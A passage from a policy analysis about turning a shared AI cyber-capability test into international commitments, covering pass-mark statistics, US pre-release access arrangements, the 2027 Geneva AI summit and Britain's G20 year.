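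The specification also needs a rule for close results. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least half the tasks. With 40 tasks, each attempted once, chance can move a score near 50% by about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about five points. But if the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, two institutes testing it independently will reach opposite verdicts about half the time, however many tasks they use. The testers can explain this to ministers, but ministers should choose the rule because it trades false alarms against missed dangers. They could, for example, require safeguards if either institute's score reaches 50%.

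Technology ministers then need the agreement of colleagues responsible for security and intelligence. Their mandate sets the pass mark, names the institutes that will run the tests, specifies when developers must give access and who may see the results, and provides the money. It is likely to stall if nobody knows which agency is in charge.

The United States already has this problem. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead this work, while NIST, which houses the American testing institute, is only consulted. The institute has its own access agreements with five leading developers, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the two arrangements would connect. A British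 official who agreed on a joint test with the institute might find that a different agency controlled access to the model.

Thirty days is also too short for every institute to test the model in turn. If each of the network's ten members needed a week alone with it, testing would take 70 days. Ministers would have to let one or two institutes test for the whole network, and the others would have to accept results they had not produced.

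The leaders' part can be a single sentence, which might promise that no company in their countries will release a model that reaches the pass mark until a named institute has confirmed that the model's safeguards work. Leaders have to make this promise because it could make their companies lose a lead over foreign rivals. The ministers' draft goes to the sherpas, and the main risk is that the final text will leave it out. That happened to a smaller item in 2026. An updated version of the G7's reporting framework, through which AI companies describe how they manage risks, came out alongside a meeting of digital ministers in May, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from Évian the following month did not mention it.

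A promise by leaders does not by itself give testers access. Each government has to turn it into a law, a condition in its contracts or a written agreement with developers, then instruct its institute and pay for the work. The Trusted AI Commons shows how easily the money can fail to arrive. Leaders should name the body that maintains the test rather than a particular version of it, because new models may soon complete every task in that version and leave the promise out of date. That body's first report should go to the next ministers' meeting and list both the models that the institutes tested and those that developers did not submit.

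### Where the test could go in 2027

A government could use the coming meetings as a sequence, although nobody planned them as one. The jobs in the table are suggestions, and none is on a published agenda.

| Meeting | Possible job for the cyber test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| G20 in Florida, December 2026 | Private talks on access to American models | The host opposes G20 rules on AI |
| UN dialogue in New York, May 2027 | Explaining the method to countries outside the network | Too many members to negotiate a pass mark |
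| Geneva summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Ministerial mandate | The host wants minimal regulation |
| Britain's G20 year, 2027 | Leaders' promise | The United States could refuse |
| Summit in the United Arab Emirates, 2028 | First report from the testers | A new host with its own priorities |

Florida is a poor place to seek a promise from leaders because the American government opposes global rules on AI. Those at the New York dialogue will at least have the scientific panel's next annual report to discuss. But a new secretary-general will have taken over by then, and participants at a July meeting summarized by Tanner and colleagues named that transition as one reason the path ahead was unclear.

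The Geneva summit looks better suited to a technical proposal than to a grand political one. Switzerland would rather host ministers responsible for AI than heads of state and government, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, presented this as a way to have "concrete" discussions. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* cites other media reports that the government decided against a leaders' meeting to save money. The budget is about six million Swiss francs. Either way, the summit series, which began as the main leader-level venue for AI safety, will probably meet at ministerial level in 2027. Ministers could still issue a mandate for a cyber test, but a promise to hold back models would have to come from another venue.

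Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is preparing the summit as the government's delegate. CERN is a good background for the job because its director has to keep scientists working with funding from many governments. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an outline from the Swiss communications office, describes a series of preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The institutes could present a specification at one of these. The summit will also run back to back with the UN telecommunications agency's AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. That would make it easier for delegates from poorer countries to attend both.

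The Swiss government's own aims are less promising. Cash.ch reports that the government wants above all to show AI companies that Switzerland is an attractive location, and that progress in international cooperation is its second goal. Sponsors will help pay for the event, although Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* says the government will not let them exert undue influence. Rösti also wants companies to write most of their own rules.

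In October 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported that Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks. A parliamentary motion then called for international rules on severe AI risks. The government rejected it in November, though it partly shared the motion's aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The same government might be more willing to accept a narrow request for a shared test than a request for rules.

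The plan for after Geneva resembles one part of the two-track proposal. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* reports that Switzerland wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later in the United Arab Emirates. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* reports that the Swiss president had already spoken in New Delhi of working with the Emirates as the 2028 host. Switzerland will also invite the countries that hosted earlier summits. Past, present and future hosts could then coordinate, as Velasco and colleagues wanted, but without the secretariat and steering committee meant to keep them to a plan.

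Britain's G20 year offers the best chance of a promise from leaders, since the foreign secretary has already said that control of AI will be central to it. The British government also coordinates the institutes' network, so it could send a test from its own institute to its sherpa without waiting for another country. The promise would also reach beyond the network, because China, India and Brazil belong to the G20 but not to the network.

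The G20 works by consensus, and a promise without the United States would miss most of the companies it was meant to bind. British officials would therefore need to secure American agreement well before the leaders met. The 30 days of access in the American order is a sensible starting point, because Washington has already accepted it. Britain could ask for its institute to share in some of that testing, and ask the G20 only to recognize the method and name who maintains it. If the Americans refused even that, Britain could seek the promise from a smaller group of countries, though it would cover far fewer of the most capable models.
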